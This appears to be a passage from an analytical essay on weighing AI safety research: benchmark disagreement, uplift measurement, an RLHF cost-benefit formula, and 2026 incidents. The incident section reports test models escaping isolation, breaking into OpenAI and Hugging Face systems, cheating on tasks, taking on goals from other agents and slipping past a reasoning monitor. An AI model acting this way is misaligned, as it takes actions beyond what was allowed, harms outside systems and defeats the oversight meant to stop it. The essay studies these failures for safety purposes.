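The negative figure for weapons knowledge also needs careful reading. It is negative mainly because models that know more biology know more dangerous biology. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) similarly points out that people may judge GPT-5 less safe than GPT-2 because GPT-5 can help design weapons and GPT-2 can't. A safeguard could keep that knowledge from users without removing it from the model.

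Later work suggests that safety benchmarks also often give conflicting results. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) examined 56 benchmarks. Those for the same capability usually ranked models in a similar order, but those for refusal, bias or the detection of unsafe content often had correlations near or below zero with others under the same label. They can conflict without being bad tests, since "safety" covers many different things, but a better score on one of them is weak evidence of lower risk in general.

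*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) found the same disagreement among tests for AI agents, which carry out tasks using tools. Llama-3.1-8B was the safest of 18 models on AgentHarm, a test of whether agents complete harmful tasks. On R-Judge, where a model reads records of agents' actions and decides whether each was unsafe, Llama-3.1-8B recognised only 4% of the harmless records as harmless. R-Judge's main score is also flawed, because a program that always answered "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models that Wang and colleagues tested.

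Their results also show that these correlations are unstable. The correlation between general knowledge and the share of harmless records recognised was 0.85 with nine models but 0.16 with 20. In another test, models with more knowledge tended to do worse at avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios, with a correlation of −0.44.

*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) proposes measuring harmful capability uplift instead, by testing what harmful tasks a person can accomplish with the model's help. This measure is closer to e in the formula. If 10% of volunteers complete a safe stand-in for a dangerous task without AI, 30% with an unguarded model and 15% with a guarded one, the safeguard removes three quarters of the uplift. The result would still depend on how closely the volunteers resembled real attackers.

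### Methods that also improve the product

Training on human preferences is the clearest case of research that helped both safety and capabilities. A researcher's note, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, pointed out that OpenAI's method made a model with 1.3 billion parameters perform as well as one with 175 billion.

Supporters of the early work argue that researchers had to get a simple method working before they could study its harder failures, such as people approving answers that look good but are wrong. More ambitious methods, including debate between models, also need a way to train on human judgements. Critics reply that the method attracted more money to capabilities research by making chatbots profitable sooner. Some also worry that the method hides bad behaviour without removing the cause.

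Weighing these arguments requires putting the acceleration and the safety benefit in the same unit. Let a be the number of years by which the research brings dangerous systems forward, and v the share of total risk that one more year of preparation would remove. Then

h = a × v.

Suppose preference training addresses 30% of catastrophic risk and removes 20% of that, the research deserves half the credit, and 20% of its contribution would not have happened otherwise. Multiplying these invented numbers gives a gross risk reduction of 0.6%. If another year of preparation would remove 10% of all risk, the research would cancel this benefit by bringing dangerous systems forward by 0.06 years, or about 22 days. People who accept these numbers could therefore still disagree about whether the research was good on balance, if some think the method sped up AI by a few days and others think it did so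 by several months.

Estimates of the safety benefit and the commercial boost from preference training research need to use the same counterfactual. If companies would have found preference training themselves a year later, they would also have had the better products a year later. Neither supporters nor critics of the research can treat one effect as dependent on it and the other as inevitable. The two effects could still differ in timing, for example if an early product set off a race that continued after rivals had caught up.

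v is also open to dispute. Extra time helps only if people use it to prepare. If faster progress produced better defences, or got the world through the dangerous period sooner, v could be close to zero or negative.

Activation probes raise fewer of these problems. A probe doesn't change the language model, so it adds nothing to the model's abilities. It could still make a company confident enough to release a model earlier.

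### The 2026 incidents as a test of coverage

In 2026, models broke into computer systems outside the companies that were testing them. These events make it possible to check whether researchers had been working on the kinds of failure that occurred.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how models in cybersecurity tests got round their isolation in July, then entered parts of the company's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic identified four incidents in which an outside partner's test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, although the models had been told it was not. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave a model internet access and the model took unauthorised actions.

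| What went wrong | Closest research | What the companies reported |
|---|---|---|
| Models looked for ways to cheat on their tasks | Reward learning, safe reinforcement learning | OpenAI compared this to a boat-racing agent from a decade earlier that collected points without finishing the race |
| Models kept trying when a task seemed impossible | Safe reinforcement learning | OpenAI is expanding training that rewards stopping safely |
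| Agents adopted goals from other agents | Prompt injection, multi-agent safety | OpenAI is training models to distrust unauthorised instructions |
| Models explained away signs that their targets were real | Alignment tests, interpretability | Anthropic's tests before release did not anticipate this |
| Nobody stopped the models in time | Monitoring, control | OpenAI's monitors of model reasoning were not running on these tests |
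| Models could reach the internet | Computer security | OpenAI's models exploited unknown software flaws, and Anthropic's partner had misconfigured its tests |

Mainstream research had covered some of these failures for years. Others fall in areas such as control and multi-agent safety, which barely appear in the counts of conference and company papers. Keeping a test environment off the internet is mostly ordinary computer security, which none of these counts was designed to measure.

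In several cases the safeguard existed but was not in use. Both companies ran the tests without the full protections they give to released models, partly to see what the models could do. OpenAI estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the models entered Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic found that the classifiers on one of its released models would have blocked the three incidents it had studied in depth. Because these safeguards were off, e in the formula was zero for these tests, however good the research was.

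The same investigations exposed weaknesses in the methods. One of Anthropic's newer monitors, which reads a model's written reasoning, would have missed the most serious of the three incidents because it misclassified the target as simulated based on that reasoning. Interpretability provided only weak evidence that the model's statements differed from its internal state. The company did not find a single root cause for the model's biased reasoning.

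One such incident isn't enough to judge a whole field. Incidents show only where protection was missing or failed, because attacks that safeguards stop don't become incidents. Suppose someone thinks a field is equally likely to be useful or useless, and an incident like this had a 60% chance of happening if the field is useful and an 80% chance if it is useless. Seeing the incident lowers the probability that the field is useful only from 50% to 43%.

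The causes are also hard to establish from outside. According to The Decoder, METR says independent investigators need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. A more thorough inquiry would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. Without such evidence, a critic can blame reward learning for a failure that came mainly from a badly configured network. Companies' estimates of what their monitors would have caught also benefit from hindsight, since staff now know what to look for.

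The incidents provide even less evidence about other dangers. They involved cyberattacks by models that were trying to complete a test, and the harm was far short of a catastrophe. A classifier that blocks questions about pathogens could be very valuable even if it was irrelevant to all of these incidents.

A larger collection of incidents and near misses would be more informative. For each one, investigators could record which safeguards worked, failed or were absent, then trace the research behind each safeguard. They would need to include attacks that safeguards stopped, and estimate how often models had the opportunity to cause harm. Anthropic has part of such a record. It searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as severe as the four it had reported, but in most of those transcripts the model probably had no chance to reach an outside system.
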